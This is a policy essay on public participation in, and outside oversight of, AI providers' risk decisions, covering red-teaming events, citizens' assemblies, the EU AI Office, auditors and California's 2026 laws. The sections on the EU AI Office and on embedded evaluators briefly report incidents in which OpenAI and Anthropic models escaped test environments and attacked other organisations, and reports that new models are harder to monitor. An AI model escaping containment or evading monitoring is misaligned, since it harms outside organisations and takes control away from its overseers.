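Public red-teaming is different because participants help evaluate a model. They try to make it produce false, biased or dangerous output and report what worked. The best-known event, supported by the White House, took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 people tested models from leading developers. A smaller event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024 combined this kind of testing with discussion of how AI might affect Black communities.

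The two events had somewhat different aims. A competition to find as many faults as possible mainly helps the developer improve its product. An event with more discussion can also help people decide whether and how to use the technology, even if it produces fewer technical findings. Researchers who interviewed 28 people involved in red-teaming AI found both aims, as well as some unease. One student worried that companies gained valuable data from participants while appearing generous for inviting them.

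Red-teaming can contribute directly to risk assessment, because a speaker of a minority dialect may find a failure that the company's own testers would miss. But the developer still decides which faults to fix and whether to release the model before fixing them. Outside organised events, testers who look for faults that the company has not asked about may also lose their accounts or face legal action for breaking its terms of use.

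### What practitioners said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023 to find out how companies treated participation internally. Nine worked at companies developing AI, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. Most could name methods of participation but had little experience using them. The most common practice was to consult specialists rather than the public, generally about a product's design or usability.

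Interviewees gave several reasons:

- Participation costs time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure.
- No team clearly had responsibility for it, so people working on it often did not know of each other.
- Companies saw little to gain from publishing what they had done, and some details could help competitors.
- It is difficult to ask people about a general-purpose model when nobody knows what others will use it for.

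One practitioner at a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. They also described a habit of talking to a few Black people and treating their approval as proof of fairness. Both remarks come from a single interviewee, so they are not evidence of how common such behaviour is.

The sample is also small, and many of those who agreed to talk already had an interest in participation. If this affected the results, it probably made companies look more active than they were. The interviews predate most of the exercises described above. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published their methods, much of their data and some of their mistakes, so the finding that companies have no incentive to share such work no longer holds for every company. Participants in their exercises had no power to decide, which is consistent with another finding from the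 interviews.

Most interviewees wanted some form of regulation to encourage participation, although one expected companies to look for ways around it. Two suggested learning from medical device regulation in the United States. They said the approval process there requires companies to involve patients.

### Advice without power

Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation involves the public to make its decisions look legitimate but keeps all the power. Sherry Arnstein, who studied city planning in the United States, made the classic version of this criticism in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power they give citizens.

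| Level | Rungs, from the top | What people can do | Example for a risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Make the decision or share in it | A panel's approval is necessary before the provider can raise the threshold |
| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, informing | Learn about the decision and give advice | The provider surveys the public and then sets the threshold itself |
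| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Listen while others try to win them over | The provider holds an event to persuade people that its threshold is safe |

Groves and colleagues place methods on this ladder and count citizens' juries, for example, as citizen power. But the public's power depends more on what happens to the result than on the method. If a company may ignore a jury's verdict, the jury is only advising it, however carefully it deliberates. By this measure, the exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all belong in the middle of the ladder.

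An advisory consultation can mislead participants if the organiser presents it as more than advisory. In its invitation, Anthropic told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab" and that the company would use the rules to instruct its chatbot directly. Most of the rules instead went into a research model that customers never used. Anthropic published this, and Huang and colleagues warn against treating the method as suitable for decisions about company governance. But someone who had seen only the invitation could reasonably have expected to have more influence.

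Supporters of consultations can reply that advice is useful even when it isn't binding. Anthropic (2023) argued in a policy memo that public input can reveal "potential blindspots" in a model's design. For example, Anthropic's staff had not included a specific principle on disability, and later adopted the one from the consultation. A survey of a thousand people is also cheap compared with training a model, so a company can look for such oversights at little expense.

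The consultations have also produced practical knowledge. The first models that Anthropic trained for its experiment put so much weight on avoiding harm that one answered "hey" with an apology. The team traced the fault to the balance of its training data and published what it had learned, along with the choices it was unsure about. Organisers of later consultations can avoid the same mistakes, and they would struggle to run one on a difficult subject such as biological risk without some experience of easier ones.

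This is a good reason to continue the experiments, but it gives the public no reason to accept a company's risk decisions, because the experiments have not dealt with those decisions. A survey on chatbot manners, for example, does not show public support for a provider's threshold for cyberattacks.

### What would make a result binding

A consultation would bind a company only if the company asked about a decision that was still open and promised to carry out the result before knowing what it was. A company could instead promise to either adopt the result or publish its reasons for rejecting it by a fixed date. That would not bind the company to the result, but it would make an unwelcome answer harder to ignore.

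Someone other than the company should choose the participants, write the briefing material and moderate the proposals. The vote example shows why, since the rule for grouping voters can determine whether a minority's objection counts. The organisers would also need to decide whose approval matters. A representative sample of Americans has no obvious authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in Kenya or Germany.

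A promise also needs enforcement. Meta already lets its Oversight Board overrule it on individual posts. A provider could similarly commit in its frontier safety framework not to raise a threshold without the approval of a citizens' panel. California could then use SB 53 to penalise a large developer that raised one without asking the panel. The company could still delete the promise and announce the change afterwards, unless the promise required the panel's consent, or at least long notice, for its own removal. A law would be firmer than a document that the company can rewrite.

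It would be easier to check whether a company obeyed a panel's threshold than whether a chatbot obeys a principle such as fairness. In the earlier election example, the provider set its own limit at 10%, and its model scored 5%. If a panel had lowered the limit to 3%, the election monitors could have seen from the published score that the provider had no right to release the model.

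## Would wider public control make risk management worse?

The citizens' panel in the election example could choose badly. Its 3% limit might keep a useful model off the market because of a danger that experts consider small. A panel whose members liked chatbots might raise the limit to 20%. Critics of wider public control also expect it to be slow and expensive, to expose secrets and to give governments a new way to censor. Some of them think democracies already have better institutions for the job.

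### Himmelreich's objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. In his view, such participation:

- rests on weak grounds, because it answers no real demand for legitimacy
- overlaps with governance structures that already exist
- takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices
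- is "morally myopic", so that the public overlooks some moral problems and creates others
- is the wrong response to the injustices that its supporters want to correct.

The point about legitimacy does not apply to systemic risks, which people may bear without ever using the model. It does apply to most AI products. For example, nobody needs a public vote on how a photo app sharpens pictures, because people who dislike the result can use another app.

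The point about overlap is harder to answer. Parliaments, regulators and courts already govern dangerous technologies, and they have budgets and procedures that a newly formed panel lacks. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper that favours participatory AI, accepts that some decisions are better left to democratic institutions and laws, and that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

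But participation duplicates the work of public institutions only where those institutions make the decision. Under the AI Act, no parliament, regulator or court sets the acceptable level of systemic risk. The overlap argument therefore supports having a public institution make that decision, not leaving it with the provider.

*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* raises a different doubt about existing institutions. It argues that people who rely on external democratic control underestimate how much AI already influences democratic processes. If voters and legislators get much of their information from chatbots, they depend on the companies they are supposed to control. However, the same doubt applies to citizens' assemblies, because their members use chatbots too.

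Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive bodies, not to reduce democracy. On this view, a parliament could set a limit on manipulation and an accountable agency could enforce it, without a mass consultation on each model. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks. They also note that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. A critic who rejects a referendum on every model may well accept a law that sets one threshold for all of them.

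#### What participation costs

France's citizens' convention on the climate, which met between October 2019 and June 2020, cost more than €5 million and took seven weekends of its 150 members' time. Holding a €5 million process for each of 20 new models would cost €100 million, but a single assembly that set a threshold for all 20 would cost €250,000 per model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so €250,000 per model is small by the industry's standards.

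*The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in public spaces, similarly proposes spending more on participation when the risk is higher. It also compares this expense with the lost trust and repair costs that result from a harmful system. That comparison is fair, although nobody knows how often an assembly would prevent such harm.

Participation can also cause injustice by favouring people with time to spare. Paying participants and providing childcare help. Choosing a few hundred people by lottery also helps, and it demands much less of the public than asking everyone to comment on every issue.

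### Do lay people misjudge rare catastrophes?

People tend to fear vivid disasters more than common dangers, and they may ignore a catastrophe that has never happened. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. A frightened public could ban a useful medical model after one widely reported accident, yet neglect the less visible danger that a model might help someone start a pandemic.

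An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, defends democratic control but describes a broader version of this worry. Democracies are vulnerable to misinformation, move slowly, sometimes change course without warning, and may ignore scientific expertise when polarised.

Lay people who disagree with experts about a risk may not be mistaken, however. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked both groups to rate how risky various technologies and activities were. Experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths per year. Lay people could estimate these deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of risk depended more on other features, such as whether an accident could kill many people at once. In the earlier choice between two versions of a model with the same expected toll, a preference for avoiding accidents that kill many people at once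 would be a value judgement, and knowing the number of deaths would not correct it.

#### Public and expert opinion on AI

Surveys about AI show the same pattern of agreement and disagreement. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks, from discrimination to the collapse of civilisation. Voters considered the risks more likely and more harmful than experts did. But both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more harmful if they occurred.

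The survey cannot show which group is closer to the truth. Voters may exaggerate the dangers because topics such as terrorism stir their emotions, while experts may play down the dangers because their own work contributes to them. The expert sample is also limited to the 1.5% who agreed to take part, out of 8,000 authors invited from leading machine-learning conferences.

Experts have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, and expertise in building models evidently does not produce agreement about the risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question.

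Ignorance does not fully explain public concern either. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Lay people do overlook some dangers. In another study the paper cites, people knew that image generators could threaten jobs but missed their own risk of legal trouble over copyright.

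AI experts are also much more hopeful about AI than the public, with 56% of them but only 17% of US adults telling a Pew survey that they expected it to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). Yet *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation. Experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center.

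This difference suggests that employers can influence experts' judgement. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) raises the same possibility about copyright. In its survey, 31% of 76 AI practitioners and 4% of 212 members of the public thought companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the copyright holders' consent. Practitioners may gain from faster research and better products, while many other people fear for their jobs. The sample was small and came partly from mailing lists and social media, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But technical skill gives nobody special authority on this question, because it is about who should benefit from whose work.

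#### Distrust of companies and of government

Most people do not want companies to manage AI risk alone. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who should manage the risks of advanced AI, about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. They describe this as trust, although the question measured a preference. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental bodies or non-governmental organisations, so less than a quarter of voters could have chosen national governments.

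Newer figures also give reason to doubt that people who distrust companies will welcome state control. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% too slowly. But more people lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI than in companies to use it responsibly. The table gives the percentages with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

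| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the shift. People seem to judge public control partly by who is in charge. A body that set risk thresholds would therefore need some independence from the government of the day, or half the country might reject its decisions after each election.

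### What 471 South Koreans decided about two reactors

Unlike a survey, an assembly gives people time to study a question before they give their views. In a 2019 review of research on such deliberation, published in Science, the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues concluded that ordinary people can deliberate well, especially when they have balanced information, expert testimony and a facilitator.

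One of the best-documented cases is South Korea's 2017 citizens' panel on nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign that year to stop the construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. Work had already begun, so his government put the question to the panel and promised to respect the result. An independent committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of them as panelists. They studied material from both sides over about a month, and in October they met for three days to discuss it and question experts. Of the 500, 471 completed the process.

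In the first survey, 36.6% wanted construction to continue, 27.6% wanted it to stop and 35.8% were undecided. At the end, when panel members had to choose, 59.5% voted to continue and 40.5% to stop. But 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power in the long run. The government resumed construction, although the president had originally promised to stop it.

The panel did not reject a feared technology outright. Its members distinguished a decision about two unfinished reactors from the country's long-term energy policy, and they did not simply adopt the view of the nuclear industry or the president. This is good evidence that lay people can weigh a technical risk once they have learned about it.

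The panel's majority could still have been wrong, even after careful study. The panel also had an easier task than an AI assembly would have. Engineers have decades of experience with reactors and their accidents, while AI experts disagree about basic facts. The people who write an AI assembly's briefing material would therefore have more influence, because members could check fewer of their claims. The assembly would need briefings from experts who disagree with each other, and an honest account of what none of them knows.

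### Secrets the public cannot debate

Nobody should publish a recipe for a nerve agent so that citizens can discuss it, but people can vote on how much risk to accept without seeing the recipe. The problem can look worse than it is because "democratising" AI sometimes means giving everyone access to the technology. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* considers such access at best a partial realisation of democratic ideals, which centre on a fair, free and equal procedure for collective decisions.

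Nuclear safety offers a precedent for opening risk limits to public debate while keeping security plans confidential. In 1987, the inspector who had led the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B power station recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could discuss them. The regulator did so the following year, proposing that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

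Legislatures also oversee intelligence agencies by letting a few elected members see secret material. This kind of oversight can fail. In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees knew that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, but they could not discuss it openly. A secret court had approved the programme under a secret interpretation of the law. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed it to the press.

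The committees had the information but could not start a public debate about what the law should allow. A small group with security clearance could check an AI provider's test results in the same way. Its review would be a better substitute for public scrutiny if the threshold were public, because voters would know which rule the group was supposed to apply and could object to it.

### Models that change faster than assemblies meet

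The South Korean process took about three months. If a provider released a new model every six weeks and an assembly had to approve each one, the second model would be ready before the assembly had finished discussing the first. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to demnext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. Its speaker, the assembly advocate Claudia Chwalisz, sees this speed as a reason for democratic governance, because companies' choices become the norm while everyone else is still debating.

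A public body can avoid the delay if it sets a threshold in advance and others apply it. A parliament may take years to agree on a blood alcohol limit for drivers, but a police officer can apply it within minutes. An assembly could likewise decide how much influence on voters is unacceptable. The AI Office or an outside evaluator could then test each new model against that limit, and the assembly could review the limit every two years. If a new model were released every six weeks, each decision would cover about 17 models.

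Another advantage of deciding early is that an assembly that set the threshold a year before a launch would not know which company's model it might stop, whereas a provider that chooses its own threshold just before the launch knows what it would lose from a delay.

The objection still applies when a model poses a danger that nobody foresaw, because no threshold would exist for it and waiting for an assembly might be reckless. A regulator could set a temporary limit that lapses unless a parliament or an assembly confirms it within, say, six months. An emergency, such as a model that is already helping attackers, would require a response within hours. The public cannot make that decision itself, but it can decide beforehand who has the power to make it and review how that power was used.

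### Repression by the state

Griffin, whose criticism of corporate risk management supports much of the case for public control, warns that state control can also be dangerous. She thinks prescriptive rules on media and communication are very likely to restrict political freedom, suppress dissent or target unpopular minorities.

State agencies already have some ways to influence what platforms remove. Police and security agencies give platforms lists of organisations they consider extremist, and report posts that break a company's own rules even if the posts are legal. Under the Digital Services Act, law enforcement agencies can become "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first. Well-meant rules can also do damage, because a platform that tightens its automatic filters to remove more illegal posts will also remove more legal ones by mistake. This tends to harm marginalised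 groups most.

Griffin's warning is mainly about executive power. Parliaments can pass repressive laws too, but people can read those laws, criticise them and challenge them in court. That is much harder when officials steer a company informally. Leaving decisions to companies does not remove this danger, because a government can pressure a handful of large companies without passing a law.

A majority can also oppress people without help from officials. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley fears a form of democracy that treats the majority's values as the true ones and pushes minorities to conform. He contrasts this with rules that stop Christians from forcing others to attend church. An assembly that decided what chatbots may say about religion would need similar restraints, such as constitutional rights that courts enforce.

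The objection is more serious for some risks than for others. A government could easily misuse a rule against manipulation by calling criticism of its policies manipulative, but it could hardly use a limit on help with making viruses to silence its opponents. To address manipulation, a limit on how much a model changes votes in any direction would be safer than a list of forbidden claims, because the limit would apply equally to a model that favoured the government.

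### Which public should decide?

A model can harm people almost anywhere, while a parliament represents one country or, in the EU's case, 27. The EU and the United States together have about a tenth of the world's population. If their legislatures agreed on an acceptable level of risk, most of the people exposed to it would have had no vote.

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should have a say in a collective decision. Under one answer, everyone whose interests the decision affects has a say. For a powerful AI model, that could mean an electorate of eight billion people. Under another, only people whom the decision can force to do something have a say. The EU could then set rules for companies in its own market, but a Kenyan voter manipulated by one of those companies' models would have no say in the rules.

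National rules may still protect outsiders. A provider that has to add a safeguard for Europe may find it cheaper to use that safeguard everywhere. But outsiders' interests can also conflict with those of voters. European legislators might accept a model with reliable safeguards in English, French and German and weak ones in Swahili, since few of their voters would suffer.

Chwalisz recommends more local governance. According to demnext, she and Stefaan Verhulst found that local and regional governments often succeed where global efforts stall, because they know local circumstances and are closer to the people. Local governance makes sense for decisions about where to use AI, such as whether a city's schools should install facial recognition. It is less suited to risks that cross borders, since a city cannot protect itself from a pandemic that starts on another continent.

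The opposite approach is a worldwide assembly. Before the UN climate summit in Glasgow in 2021, the organisers of a Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery and brought them together online. The experiment showed that such a meeting is possible, but no government had to follow its advice. International organisations have more power, and the voters in the 2024 survey preferred them. But these organisations represent governments, and citizens of some countries cannot vote their governments out.

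No available body, including a company's board, represents everyone at risk, but an elected legislature at least answers to some of them. Because no legislature represents everyone, there is reason for caution when one claims to accept a risk on behalf of the whole world. There is much less reason to object when a country demands more safety than others do, because the stricter rule adds no danger for people abroad, although it may delay benefits for them.

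### Which steps remain open to the public

The objections apply to different parts of the risk management cycle.

| Objection | What it removes from public decision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap and cost | Consultations on every test, safeguard and release | One decision on acceptable risk that covers many models |
| Competence | Evaluating models and estimating probabilities | Which harms to look for and how much risk to accept |
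| Secrecy | Examining dangerous test results and the details of safeguards | The acceptable level, and which useful functions people should give up for safety |
| Speed | Applying the level to each model and responding to emergencies | Setting the level in advance and revising it |
| State abuse | Deciding which lawful opinions a model may express | Limits on physical dangers, and measures that treat all opinions alike |
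| Scope | Accepting a risk on behalf of people in other countries | Minimum safety standards for models on a country's own market |

Most of these objections do not rule out letting the public set the acceptable level of risk, though its control needs limits where speech or people abroad are concerned. It is harder to say who should decide whether to release a model. If the threshold is clear and the test result is well below it, officials or the provider can apply the rule. When a result is ambiguous, someone has to make a new value judgement within days. The public could later demand reasons and change the rule for the next model, but this one would already be in use.

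## Which outside bodies could check or take over the decisions?

When a test result is ambiguous, the provider currently decides alone whether to release the model. A public supervisor, an auditor, a licensed private verifier or an evaluator working inside the company could check that decision, and a legislature could settle part of it in advance. Whether any of them makes a difference depends on who appoints and pays it, what it may see and what it may stop.

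These bodies also differ in expertise, independence and democratic mandate. A security engineer on loan from another AI company would bring expertise but little independence from the industry, while a retired judge would be independent but might struggle to interpret the test results. Neither would have a democratic mandate, which comes only from voters or from a body that answers to them.

### The European Commission

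Of these bodies, the Commission has the strongest powers already in force. The EU's governments nominate its members, the European Parliament approves and can dismiss them, and public money pays the staff of its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and information from model providers under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

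The AI Office's first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content.

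It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information". Where the AI Office supervises finished AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. The difference between binding and simple requests may matter little in practice, because a provider that didn't reply would make an evaluation of its model more likely.

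In October, the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents that summer in which their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. It made the request after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the office followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

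The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI by early December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings would test whether the Act covers these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree on this. The Act exempts research activities, and the models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applied, the Commission could recall a model from the market but would have little say over the testing stage, when these models did their damage.

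The Commission is independent of the companies, which neither choose nor pay its staff, but it still relies heavily on information from them. Three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

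It also faces political pressure that an auditor does not. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a decision to recall an American model could start a trade dispute. Its mandate is also indirect. If it began to set the acceptable level of risk through enforcement, it would face Palumbo's objection that this choice belongs to the legislature.

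### Auditors whom the company pays

As a second form of supervision, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Each platform chooses its auditor and must give it access to data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the platform related consulting in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

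These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but others remain. For their first audits, Google and Meta both hired EY, which also audits their financial accounts. The Act permits this, although a harsh report could endanger the firm's other business with the company. The platform also supplies part of the standard it is judged by, because it gives the auditor its own benchmarks for measuring compliance.

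Auditors have criticised the platforms that pay them, as LinkedIn's auditor did over the company's handling of complaints. But they cannot stop a platform from acting, and a platform may reject their recommendations if it explains why.

Pollution audits provide good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues found in 2013 that these auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when about 59% did. In an experiment with several hundred plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

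The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fixed fee. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI model. Still, the experiment suggests that even competent auditors can mislead the public if the company they inspect can replace them.

Illinois's SB 315 requires AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that released a model every six weeks would have eight or nine releases between audits, so the public can learn more from an annual audit about a company's procedures than about any particular release. If the auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, the developer will still choose how much risk to accept.

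### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want to use private expertise without leaving the value judgements to industry. They see two problems with current AI governance. Legislatures and regulators have trouble translating laws into technical requirements, which they call the technical deficit. When governments hand this work to industry standards bodies, people who answer to no voters make choices about values, which is the democratic deficit. Their proposal has four steps:

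1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that banks' AI systems may approve.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this outcome, and keeps auditing them.
3. It obliges companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to invest in better and cheaper methods.

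A private regulator could write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations, as a public one does. It could also develop new tools. Hadfield and Clark imagine a private regulator that requires banks to let its software sample their transactions automatically, and they doubt that the public sector would build such tools.

Competition could also make regulators more lenient. A company would like to hire the most lenient licensed regulator, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could look for the rating agency that gave their mortgage securities the best grade. Under the proposal, the government guards against this by auditing regulators, and one that fails to achieve the required outcome can lose its licence.

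That defence works for fraud because fraud happens every day, so the government soon has enough data to compare regulators. It works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a careful regulator approves models that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a major accident, and a careless one approves models with a 1 in 1,000 chance. After 100 releases each, the chance of no accident is about 99% for the careful regulator and 90% for the careless one. Since there would probably be no accidents under either regulator, the government would have to compare their methods instead, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

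Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee. His job is no reason to dismiss the idea, but a government that adopted it should not let AI companies write the licensing rules.

#### What California enacted

In September 2026, California passed two laws that resemble parts of this proposal. One of them, SB 813, first went through several very different versions. The spring 2025 version would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI. Legislators removed the commission and the state standards on 24 August 2026, six days before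 the Senate's final vote of 37 to 0.

The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company under assessment may pay them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. No company has to hire one. Each organisation must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but it does not have to report what it found in any model.

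A company's main incentive to volunteer is legal. If someone sues over harm from its model, the fact that it was audited under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws must first register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the full rules. Auditors may not review their own work, and an audit team may not include anyone who held a responsible role in the matter at the company within the past 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards still has a reason to be lenient.

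The auditor must describe any gaps in the evidence and access it received, which would help outsiders judge how thorough the audit was. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

California has created a licence for verifiers, as in a regulatory market, but the government doesn't set the required outcome and developers don't have to buy verifiers' services. A developer can therefore choose its own level of acceptable risk, hire no verifier and still comply with both laws.

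Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the two bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association to which OpenAI belongs, opposed them. In a letter on SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that the state should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. It also noted that the bill required no minimum experience from verifiers and no independent validation of their methods, so a state designation might give weak organisations credibility with courts and the public.

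That last objection is strong, and it applies to any licensing scheme in a young field. The association also warned that the rule on lawsuits could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, though this might be an advantage for people exposed to the risk. The association would prefer companies to run their own risk management programmes and impact assessments, but that would add no outside check.

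California may soon go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and to consult experts on stricter measures. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they propose that:

- the state sets baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow
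- companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment
- the state can order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
- it can also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Hadfield was one of the expert advisers, and the first two proposals would add the parts of her model that SB 813 lacks. They would also restore state standards less than three months after legislators removed them. Most of this would need new legislation, and Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

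### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could catch problems that an annual audit misses. The attacks of that summer happened while the companies were testing their models, and an evaluator with access to the test logs might have noticed within hours that an agent had left its test environment.

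A company that promises outside evaluation can still choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, who pays them, which systems they can access and whether they may publish a disagreement to find out whether Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their word. If evaluators can only advise, the release decision also stays with the company.

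California has since considered making this kind of access compulsory. Newsom's September order asked experts to study whether large developers should have verifiers on site, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. A legal duty would matter most when a company and its evaluators disagree, because the company then has the strongest reason to send them away.

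The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor the week before a launch could not be fined for breaking the accord. Public commitments still have some value, because journalists and employees can point out when a company breaks them. But Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI, so the companies have little reason to fear that he will replace the accord with a law.

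### A limit set by parliament

If a legislature has already decided how much risk the public should bear, none of these bodies has to. The Netherlands did this for floods after the North Sea broke through dikes in the south-west in 1953 and killed 1,836 people. The government appointed a committee of experts, for which the mathematician David van Dantzig weighed the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. Dutch governments have expressed flood safety in probabilities ever since.

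The current standards go back to a law that took effect in 2017, after years of research and negotiation with the regional authorities that maintain the dikes. They rest on a political decision that, by 2050, nobody behind the main dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Engineers then worked out what this meant for each stretch of dike:

Highest acceptable chance of a flood = acceptable risk of death ÷ (share of people still there × chance that each of them dies)

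For example, suppose half the residents of an area would leave in time and 1 in 100 of the others would die. The highest acceptable chance of a flood is then 1/100,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01), or 1 in 500 per year. The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people at once or do exceptional economic damage.

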